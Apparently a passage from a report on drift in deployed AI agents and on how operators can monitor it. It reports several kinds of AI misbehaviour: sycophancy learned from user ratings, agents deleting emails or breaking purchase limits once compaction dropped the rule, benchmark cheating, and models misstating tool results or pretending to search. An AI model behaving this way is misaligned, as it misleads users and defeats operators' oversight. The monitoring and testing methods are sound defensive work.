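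The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewards highly rated answers, and the update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the influence of the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

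The update scored well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. A model that learns to flatter people will tend to look better when approval is the measure. The retailer could make the same mistake by both tuning and testing its refund agent on satisfaction scores. Customers would probably give high scores to an agent that approved every claim.

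Public use revealed the problem within about three days of the start of the release, and OpenAI completed the reversal within about five. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

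Few companies could expect to find a subtle fault as fast, because few have so many users who will complain publicly about a chatbot's tone. A customer who receives a refund she was not entitled to has no reason to complain. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, so the case shows that behaviour changed but not by how much. An agent with the same tendency might agree to actions as well as opinions, but the post-mortem concerns a chatbot and contains no evidence on that.

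### Changes around the model

OpenAI's emergency repair is also evidence that changing the instructions alone can change how a released system behaves. OpenAI says the new instructions mitigated much of the harm before the company replaced the model, but again it gives no measurement. Rewording instructions later had a similar partial effect on its internal coding agents.

Faults in the serving system can change behaviour even when the model and its instructions stay the same. Agents are especially exposed to them because they need to remember what they have done. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a widely used framework. All included files for running the agent in a container, a packaged copy of a program that a platform such as Docker can stop and replace at any time. LangGraph is designed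 for agents that save their progress and resume later, but the platform is designed for containers that hold nothing of lasting value. The agent therefore loses its memory when its container is replaced, even though LangGraph and the platform both work as documented.

Of the 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests, 99 (37%) would lose it in a restart, and 110 (42%) would lose it when the container is replaced, as happens in an ordinary update. An update meant to change only the agent's instructions could therefore also erase its memory of open cases.

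The opposite problem is an agent that repeats something it has already done. According to LangGraph, resuming a run may repeat steps from before the interruption, including payments. When its production server shuts down, it gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker by default kills the program after 10. In all eight deployments where Mastouri and colleagues could check this, the platform would cut the work short. If that happened after the agent paid the £38 but before it recorded the payment, it might pay again. The payment tool can prevent this by rejecting a second refund for the same kettle.

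The researchers made these judgements by reading code and configuration files rather than watching systems in use. They also tested 12 systems by triggering restarts and similar events. Fourteen of the 16 failures they predicted occurred, and all seven cases they expected to work did, so the files seem to be a good guide to what would go wrong. Researchers can't tell from the files how often users encounter these failures, and commercial systems may be better built than open-source projects.

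The effects of changes to tools and data are harder to judge from published work. In laboratory tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models coped well when tools had new names or data formats, but those changes kept the meaning intact. If a price field switches from pounds to pence without a label, an agent, like a new employee, has no reliable way of knowing.

### Rules lost when context is shortened

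Behaviour can also change within a single run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run approaches the limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the earlier messages and continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. The agent needs the task and the progress made to continue, but not a rule such as "ask me before you send any money", so such a rule is easier to leave out of the summary.

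In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in a staged experiment. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 laboratory sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept the rule. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

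Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026), a wider laboratory study, tested seven models on nine staged tasks. Sessions included a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later a request that would break it. With the rule in view, no model broke it. The models broke it in 30% of sessions after compaction, compared with 47% of sessions that never included the rule, so compaction removed a large part of the rule's effect but not all.

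The same laboratory study found that the choice of model for writing the summary mattered more than the choice of model for acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though each group had only 15 sessions. Compaction also raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, but had no effect when the rule was part of the system message, which many harnesses do not summarise. The retailer's refund limit would therefore be safe in the system message, but a customer's request not to use her old card would be at risk because it arrives in the conversation.

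The 30% figure is not an estimate of the rate for real agents, because the study deliberately used very short summaries. When it varied the word limit, the violation rate rose from 7% at 300 words to 28% at 15. Violations of arbitrary company policies rose the most, by 50 points, while violations of rules against obviously harmful acts, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points on average. Models tend to refuse such acts anyway.

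In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent, Claude Code. They used a language model to list 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries produced by compaction kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the constraints about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. When a different model judged the summaries, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

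This is much better than the average of 17% that Wang and colleagues found in laboratory tests. One reason is probably that they inserted most of their rules once, at the start of long conversations about other things, and mainly tested smaller, freely available models. Real users also state many constraints that describe the product, and a summary of the work would include those. The real sessions are the better guide for a coding agent, but Salle and colleagues only checked whether the summary contained each instruction, not whether the agent later broke it.

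They also measured how losses build up in laboratory runs. ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild existing software, has three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns. Some of the rise may occur because the GPT models, which lost more rules than Claude Opus 4.6, count more heavily in the later averages. At the lowest limit, they went through 15 to 28 compactions per run.

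Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores on the laboratory tasks hardly changed whether the harness compacted the conversation early or late, because the agents could reread their own files to recover their progress. They could not recover the rules this way, because the rules existed only in the conversation. A team that watched only success rates would therefore conclude that compaction was harmless. However, Salle and colleagues found that the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why the cheating started.

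### Whether long runs cause gradual decline

Some researchers suspect that agents also get steadily worse during a run, even without suddenly losing their instructions. The most alarming figures come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), whose results are all simulated. Rath modelled 847 workflows involving several agents, giving the agents behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and two older Claude models. In the simulation, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% once agents had drifted.

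Rath defines drift using an index from 0 to 1 that combines twelve measures, including the similarity of answers over time, the choice of tools, agreement between agents and how often people have to step in. In the paper's simulations, agents that score below 0.70 need about three times as much human help as those that score above 0.85. But the need for human help is part of the index, so some of that difference follows from the definition. A simulation like this can show what would happen if small errors reinforced each other, but not whether they do so in real agents, so it isn't a good reason for the retailer to restart its agent every 73 interactions.

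In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from measured model outputs. They compared the probabilities that three smaller models assigned to each next word with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model they treated as the standard. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If long conversations caused steady decline, the divergence should rise from turn to turn. In laboratory conversations, it instead fluctuated around a fairly stable level.

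To describe this, they fitted the change in divergence from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

where D(t) is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by a fall, and the expected change is zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in a rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4.

A negative b is weaker evidence for a stabilising force than it looks. Values that jump at random around a fixed average also give a b of about −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, and in a series that short even a quantity that wanders without limit can produce a negative b. The measurements support the claim that these models did not get steadily worse over a few turns, but they provide little evidence about what happens by turn 80.

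The level at which behaviour settles also matters. In simulated shopping and airline conversations, a judge model rated the three models' replies at only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 on average. Reminding the models of their goal raised the averages to between 3.3 and 3.4 and cut the divergence by 6 to 12%. Reminders did not always help. In the rewriting task, they slightly raised the estimated level for the larger Llama model, from 14.8 to 15.7.

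Dongre and colleagues tested models that played the customer rather than the agent, in short conversations without compaction. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding that summaries lose rules. An average over thousands of word choices could stay level even if an agent lost one crucial instruction.

A measure that works on ordinary records could eventually help settle the question. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose one that estimates how much each message influences the next. They calculated it on recorded dialogues with no known faults, so nobody yet knows whether it would detect one.

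### Which causes are documented in real use

The evidence is strongest for new model versions. Outside researchers have compared date-stamped versions directly, OpenAI has explained a failed release in detail, and teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues reported that newer models could break working agents. The first two sources mainly concern chat models, but agents depend on the same models. OpenAI has also described the effects of changed instructions, though its accounts cover only problems it noticed and chose to publish. Mastouri and colleagues studied serving faults using configuration files and deliberately induced failures, not agents in use.

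Real coding sessions confirm that summaries of an agent's earlier context drop instructions, but the evidence that agents then break those instructions comes from staged experiments. The retailer will probably learn more about changes in tools, data and customers from its own dated records than from published studies. The claim that agents gradually get worse over months of work is based on simulations.

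Research on this subject is limited. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether results remain valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. One person screened the papers, and the counts don't measure their quality, but the imbalance is large. To measure gradual decline properly, researchers would have to follow a working agent for months while keeping its model, instructions and tools fixed. None of the studies of long runs described here did that.

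## Detecting a change and finding its cause

The retailer can look for changes in its refund agent by rerunning a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, every week and after every update, and by grading a sample of live cases. The suite's tasks stay the same, so a lower score suggests that the agent or its test environment has changed. Live cases reflect what customers ask for now, including requests nobody thought to test. Scores on either one can change while scores on the other stay steady. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends using both.

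| What happens | Regression suite | Graded live cases |
|---|---|---|
| After Christmas, many more customers return gifts without an order number | Steady, because its tasks are the same | Success falls |
| The live order database starts listing prices in pence, but the test copy still uses pounds | Steady | Success falls |
| A new model mishandles bulk orders, which make up 10% of the suite and 0.1% of live cases | Falls by up to 10 points | Barely moves |
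| The returns period changes from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the suite's expected answers | Falls, although the agent is right | Steady |

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses simulations that pair offline test scores with live outcomes. In these simulations, a monitor on the test scores caught shifts in those scores, and a monitor on live A/B tests caught some changes in how well the scores predicted outcomes. Even together, the two monitors can still miss a change. In one simulated case, the A/B test monitor detected a break in only 1.7% of runs.

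### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of cases and the retailer wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level), and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (80% power). The number of independent cases it needs from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

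where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.85, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases per version. At three minutes a case, staff would spend 34 hours grading each version.

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. The retailer would need about 2,500 cases per version to detect a fall from 90% to 87.5%. It would need about 3,900 per version to detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.6% in the share of cases with a refund but no identity check, though a program can check every case for this error.

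A regression suite needs fewer tasks because both versions attempt the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference on each task and then averaging, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. If 7% of tasks go from success to failure with the new version and 2% go the other way, the net fall is still 5 points, but the retailer would need only about 275 tasks to detect it with the same power.

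### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

The 680 cases have to be distinct. Running 68 tasks ten times each also produces 680 results, but if the agent always fails on orders paid for with gift cards, the tenth failure on the same order adds almost no new information.

One way to measure this is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies to agents. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of one task. With K runs of each task, the results are worth about as much as

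total runs / [1 + (K − 1) × intraclass correlation]

independent cases. If the correlation is 0.5, the 680 results are worth 680 / 5.5, or about 124 cases. If it is 1, they are worth only 68.

Real agents can come close to the extreme. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes tests in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of four runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

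Those tests also show that the margin of error depends on the question. The standard error for one session is about 1.0 percentage point when checking whether the agent's score on the same 128 tasks has changed. It is about 3.0 points, by the variance formula from Milletarì and Kundu, when predicting the agent's success on other tasks of the same kind. Treating the 512 runs in a session as independent gives 1.75 points, which is too large for the first question and too small for the second.

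Repeated runs are still worthwhile when individual results vary a lot. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 6.6 points, so the tester needs more questions to detect smaller differences.

### The problem of checking every day

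The sample-size formula assumes a single comparison, but the retailer will probably check a dashboard every morning. If it runs an independent test at the 5% level on each of 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a fixed test of this kind, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes.

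*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms from repeating a test on a rolling window of recent results every time a new result arrived. Li calls this method the industry default. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another, though the streams were only 1,200 items long.

The retailer could make each daily test stricter. A 0.17% significance level on each of 30 days keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm near 5%, but roughly doubles the number of cases each test needs. Testing each day separately also wastes evidence, because five slightly bad days in a row may be a stronger sign of a change than one very bad day.

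### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from normal. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) places language model monitoring in the same tradition of change detection, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page.

Suppose staff grade 100 random cases a day. They normally find about 10 failures, and the retailer wants to know if the number rises to 15. It takes the midpoint, 12.5, as its reference value and updates the sum each day:

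new sum = max(0, old sum + today's failures − 12.5)

It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 10. In the following run, a new model increases the true failure rate to 15% starting on day 5.

| Day | Failures | Failures minus 12.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 14 | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 17 | +4.5 | 9.5 |
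| 8 | 15 | +2.5 | 12.0, alarm |

An older kind of control chart checks each day separately and raises an alarm when a result is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means more than 19 failures. None of these days would have triggered an alarm.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 10 would give a false alarm less than once a year on average and detect the rise to 15% in about five days. A threshold of 5 would detect it in about three days but give a false alarm every month or two. The chart is also tuned to one size of change, so if failures rose only to 12 a day, the sum would still tend to fall back to zero.

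A CUSUM needs a stable period to define what is normal, and conversations with a model may not provide one. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested change detectors on dialogues and found that quality declined from the first turn, even in the dialogues meant as a stable reference. For one quality measure, no threshold met a 5% false-alarm target in most configurations, and a CUSUM threshold set on GPT-4o-mini did not carry over to other models. The other measures detected at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns. The retailer should therefore set its limits from its own agent's records and check them again after changing the model.

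### Tests that allow continuous checking

Some sequential tests limit the total chance of a false alarm however often someone checks the results. One kind works like a series of bets. The retailer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that its agent fails in at most 10% of cases. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.5, and each success by about 0.944. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944, which is 1 after rounding, so the bets make no money on average.

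By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so the retailer can check after every case and raise an alarm at £20 while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm within that limit. If the failure rate were 15% from the start, the money would reach £20 after roughly 250 cases on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 680 above, because this test assumes the retailer already knows the normal failure rate and does not have to measure it.

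Fixed bets work badly if the change comes late. After 1,000 cases at the normal failure rate, the retailer would typically have a tiny fraction of a penny left and would need about 900 cases at the higher rate to get back to £1. A CUSUM avoids this because it never falls below zero, but it lacks the lifetime guarantee. Li's test sets each bet using earlier results, so the bets are small or zero while those results show no sign of a change.

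In Li's experiments, this test raised a false alarm on 3% of unchanged streams. It detected a subtle change in 97% of streams from one dataset and 83% from the other. Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, had similarly few false alarms when carefully calibrated, but it detected the same change in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively. The sequential test still needed a median of about 500 items or more to detect the change. Li built these streams from existing assistant answers and summaries, and the changes were in the grader, so the results don't show how well the test would detect a change in a working agent.

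### Shukla's adaptive monitoring

An agent's success rate may hold steady while its costs, response times or customer ratings change together. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a method that watches many measures at once. It works as follows:

1. The monitor converts each measure into a score showing how many standard deviations it is from its recent average. The default window is the last 80 readings.
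2. It combines these scores into five groups: capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, human interaction, and economic impact.
3. For each group, it keeps a running average that gives a quarter of the weight to the newest value and three quarters to the previous average. It flags the group if its current value is too far from that average.
4. It also checks whether the five values form an unusual combination, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the values normally vary together. For example, faster replies and lower safety scores might each look normal but rarely occur together.
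5. A flag on the combination triggers human review or an automatic response.

Shukla tested this method on simulated workflows with inserted faults. For goal drift, in which agents stray from their instructions, it took 5.6 seconds to raise an alarm, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits. The false-positive rate fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. Detection took 9.8 seconds with only the running averages and 10.1 seconds with only the check on combinations. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

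These results are weak evidence about deployed agents, because the drift was simulated. The paper also describes 8,400 events from a production assistant, in which two people marked the anomalies, but does not report results for them separately. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The text gives the time saved compared with fixed limits as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across types of fault, but the paper's averages imply savings of 6.7 seconds for goal drift and 7.5 seconds for safety violations. The paper has since appeared in a journal.

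Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when the monitor checks every event. The default setting for the check on combinations is meant to give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If that rate applied to each of 8,400 events over two weeks, staff would receive about 84 false alarms.

A moving baseline can also adapt to the change it should detect. With Shukla's default weights, the running average moves 94% of the way to the new level within ten updates of a sudden, lasting change. If quality declines steadily, the average stays only three updates behind, so a slow decline may never produce a gap large enough to detect.

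*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrated this problem in a simulation. Five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, 10 of which had answers that changed over time. A chart with fixed limits kept raising alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Limits based on the last 200 steps mostly avoided those alarms. They also caught an agent whose answers became useless over 10 steps, but mostly missed one whose answers became useless over 800. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off. The retailer could reduce the risk of missing a gradual decline by also comparing each month's results with those from the original release, though some differences may be legitimate.

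### Testing a new model before adopting it

When the retailer knows that a new model is coming, it can test for changes before customers meet them. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a procedure for companies that depend on models they do not control:

1. The company writes down which failures it will not accept, with a measurable limit for each.
2. It groups its tests by risk, so that a gain in one area cannot hide a loss in another.
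3. It runs each test several times, and records the model version and date.
4. It compares each group's results with the limits. If any group fails, the company holds back the new model until someone has reviewed the problem. The company might then change its instructions, keep the old model or redesign the task, and it repeats the tests before release.

Their example is a coding assistant that might have to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time, and have no security violations. The retailer might allow its refund agent no payments above the purchase price and no refunds before an identity check, and set a separate limit for wrong decisions under the returns policy.

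Chishti and colleagues tried part of this on seven Claude models. They entered 25 coding prompts by hand in the web interface and ran each three to five times. Database and login tasks stayed stable across models, while tasks requiring structured data often broke. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. Grouping tests by risk therefore revealed problems that an overall score could have hidden.

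A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the supplier had changed its systems without notice, but random variation could explain the different results equally well.

Chishti and colleagues call their trial exploratory and acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by intuition. They tested models writing code rather than agents using tools, and nobody has yet shown that such a gate reduces failures after release. Three to five runs are far too few to enforce a limit of zero. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and the retailer would need about 300 clean runs to lower that upper bound to 1%.

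A fixed limit can also reject a good model by chance. If the rule is "more than 95%" and the retailer makes 20 runs, the model has to pass all 20. A model that succeeds 97% of the time fails this test 46% of the time, and one that succeeds only 90% of the time passes it 12% of the time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide.

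Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in success rate with 90% power takes about 100 runs per scenario. That matches a one-sided test against a success rate already known to be 90%. If the retailer also had to measure the old version, it would need about 210 runs of each version per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, one check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simple agents cost much less to test. Bhardwaj's 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

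Stopping a test early also saves money. In Wald's sequential test, the tester updates a running score after each run and stops once the evidence clearly favours "no worse" or "worse". Bhardwaj reports that this cut the number of runs by 78% in tests of five models on three tasks. He also claims that analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones saves 100%, but records of the old model can't show how a new one will behave.

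### Narrowing down the cause

An alarm shows the retailer that a measurement has changed, but not why. Regrading old traces is an easy place to start, because the grader may have changed while the agent stayed the same. If May's traces scored 90% in May but the current grader gives them 83%, at least part of the apparent fall comes from the grader.

Li proposes doing this continuously by having the current grader regrade a fixed set of human-labeled examples at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these examples, so a growing gap between the grader's scores and the human labels suggests that the grader has changed. With 200 examples, and one regraded for every five new items, the method detected a real change of grading model in all 60 streams from one dataset and 50 of 60 from the other. With only 50 examples, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the change in 7% of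 streams from each dataset.

Sparse checks can also lead the retailer to identify the wrong cause. In another experiment, Li made the grader much harsher, and the smaller set of examples revealed the change so slowly that the method attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 streams. The human labels also need occasional review, because they go out of date if the retailer changes its standards.

The retailer should then check that the agent's components are still connected properly. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents for an early-stage audit agent with known faults in the connections between its components. In 220 runs, their monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because the connection faults hid the difference. The test was synthetic and covered only one unfinished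 system, but checking for missing data and failed calls takes little time.

### A worked case

Suppose the live success rate falls from 90% in May to 83% in June, and regrading rules out the grader as the cause. The retailer's dated records show that it adopted a new model on 1 June, told the agent to keep replies to two sentences, and replaced its policy-search tool. Gift returns also increased in June.

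The retailer takes 1,000 random cases from each month and runs them in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. It starts with the May set-up and switches one part at a time to the June version, then starts with the June set-up and switches one part at a time back. The invented results below include the most useful combinations.

| Model | Instructions | Search tool | Cases | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
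| Old | Old | Old | May | 90% |
| New | Old | Old | May | 90% |
| Old | New | Old | May | 89% |
| Old | Old | New | May | 90% |
| Old | Old | Old | June | 87% |
| New | New | New | June | 83% |
| Old | New | New | June | 86% |
| New | Old | New | June | 87% |

The changed mix of cases accounts for about 3 of the 7 points, since the old agent also does worse on June's cases. The new model does no harm by itself, and the new instructions alone lower performance by at most 1 point, but together they seem to lower it by about 4 points. Restoring either the old model or the old instructions recovers most of that loss. If the retailer had only tested each change separately on the May set-up, it would have concluded that neither was responsible for the drop.

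The traces show why. When a customer has bought several items and reports that one is broken, the agent should ask which one. The old model asked even when that took a third sentence. The new model follows the two-sentence limit strictly, so it skips the question and refunds the first item on the order. The retailer can therefore keep the new model and restore the old instructions. The extra gift returns need a better procedure.

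With 1,000 cases per combination, a 1-point difference could easily be chance. The 4-point recovery from restoring the instructions is much more convincing, partly because both versions were run on the same cases. The 3-point difference between May's and June's cases is less certain because the cases come from different customers. At Bhardwaj's average of 3 cents a run, all 8,000 runs would cost about $240, plus grading. Testing every combination of two models, two sets of instructions, two tools and two sets of cases would take sixteen rows instead of eight.

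Reruns may not match the original cases. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that replays chosen parts of a recorded run and executes the rest live. The retailer could keep the order record and policy text fixed while testing new code for the refund step. In tests on six recorded failures, the software's checks always failed with the faulty code and always passed with repaired or harmlessly changed code. The tests used simulated model calls, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works with a live model.

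### What a pinned model version leaves out

Many suppliers let customers pin a model version by requesting a specific dated release instead of the newest one. Pinning prevents a planned upgrade from changing the agent unexpectedly, but instructions, tools, data and customers can still change. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the supplier may also change the software or hardware behind a pinned version, or even the model itself. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the interface customers used. One fault misrouted up to 16% of requests.

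Rerunning the complete May set-up therefore helps show whether something outside the retailer's records has changed. In the worked case it still scored 90%, so a hidden change at the supplier probably didn't cause the fall. A score of 85% would have meant that something outside those records had changed.

Outside tests can sometimes detect such changes directly. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of a service's answers with samples taken earlier or from a published copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which can reveal even a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the reachable services it checked on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned those probabilities.

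A confirmed change in the model gives engineers a first place to look for the cause of the agent's new behaviour, but it does not prove that the model change was responsible. *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges this limit of its own detection method. To confirm the cause, engineers need to run the old and new models on the same cases, which they can't do if the supplier has withdrawn the old one.

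## Using deployment records to test the next version

The retailer ran old and new versions of its agent on the same real cases to find out why the success rate had fallen. A developer can run a similar test before a release to forecast how often the new version will misbehave. OpenAI published one such method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. It gives a new model the opening of past real conversations and measures its next response.

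OpenAI was already testing new models on prompts from real use, but it had picked prompts that earlier models handled badly. It warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent those in average traffic. For example, GPT-5.1 produced disallowed content on 15.9% of the difficult prompts about hate, but only 0.038% of its responses in real use contained hateful content.

### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure as follows:

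1. OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in a set-up as close as possible to the real service.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
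4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of simulated responses that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast came.

The last step makes the method unusually easy to check. A forecast of 25 hateful responses per 100,000 can be compared with what happens in later use, and some of OpenAI's forecasts turned out to be wrong. A benchmark score of 90% can't be tested this way because it is not a prediction about users.

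### The data behind the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. With four releases, they could make three forecasts, each from the previous model's conversations.

They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include claiming to have finished work that the model has not done and misstating what a tool returned, both of which would matter a great deal to the retailer. However, the sample left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, traffic from customers' own software and any conversation with an attached file, so it represents ordinary chat much better than it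 represents agents.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and replaced the forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the team made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome, but after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

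### Predicting which way a rate will move

Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts for nine content categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the six changes the difficult prompts missed were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change.

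In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, neither much better than chance. Before a release, a developer can't know which rates will change a lot, only how large a change the simulation forecasts. Based on the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in about 12 of the 27 cases, and was right about the direction in 10 of them. A large forecast change therefore deserves attention, but a small one provides little information.

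### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all 60 forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means forecasting 15 or about 6.7. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that simply copied the previous model's rates would probably correlate well too, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every release.

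Williams and colleagues tested that simple forecast directly. They scored each prediction with

loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate. The loss is smallest when p equals q. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The simulation therefore had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. Five of the 20 categories show how mixed the results were.

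| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting fabricated facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

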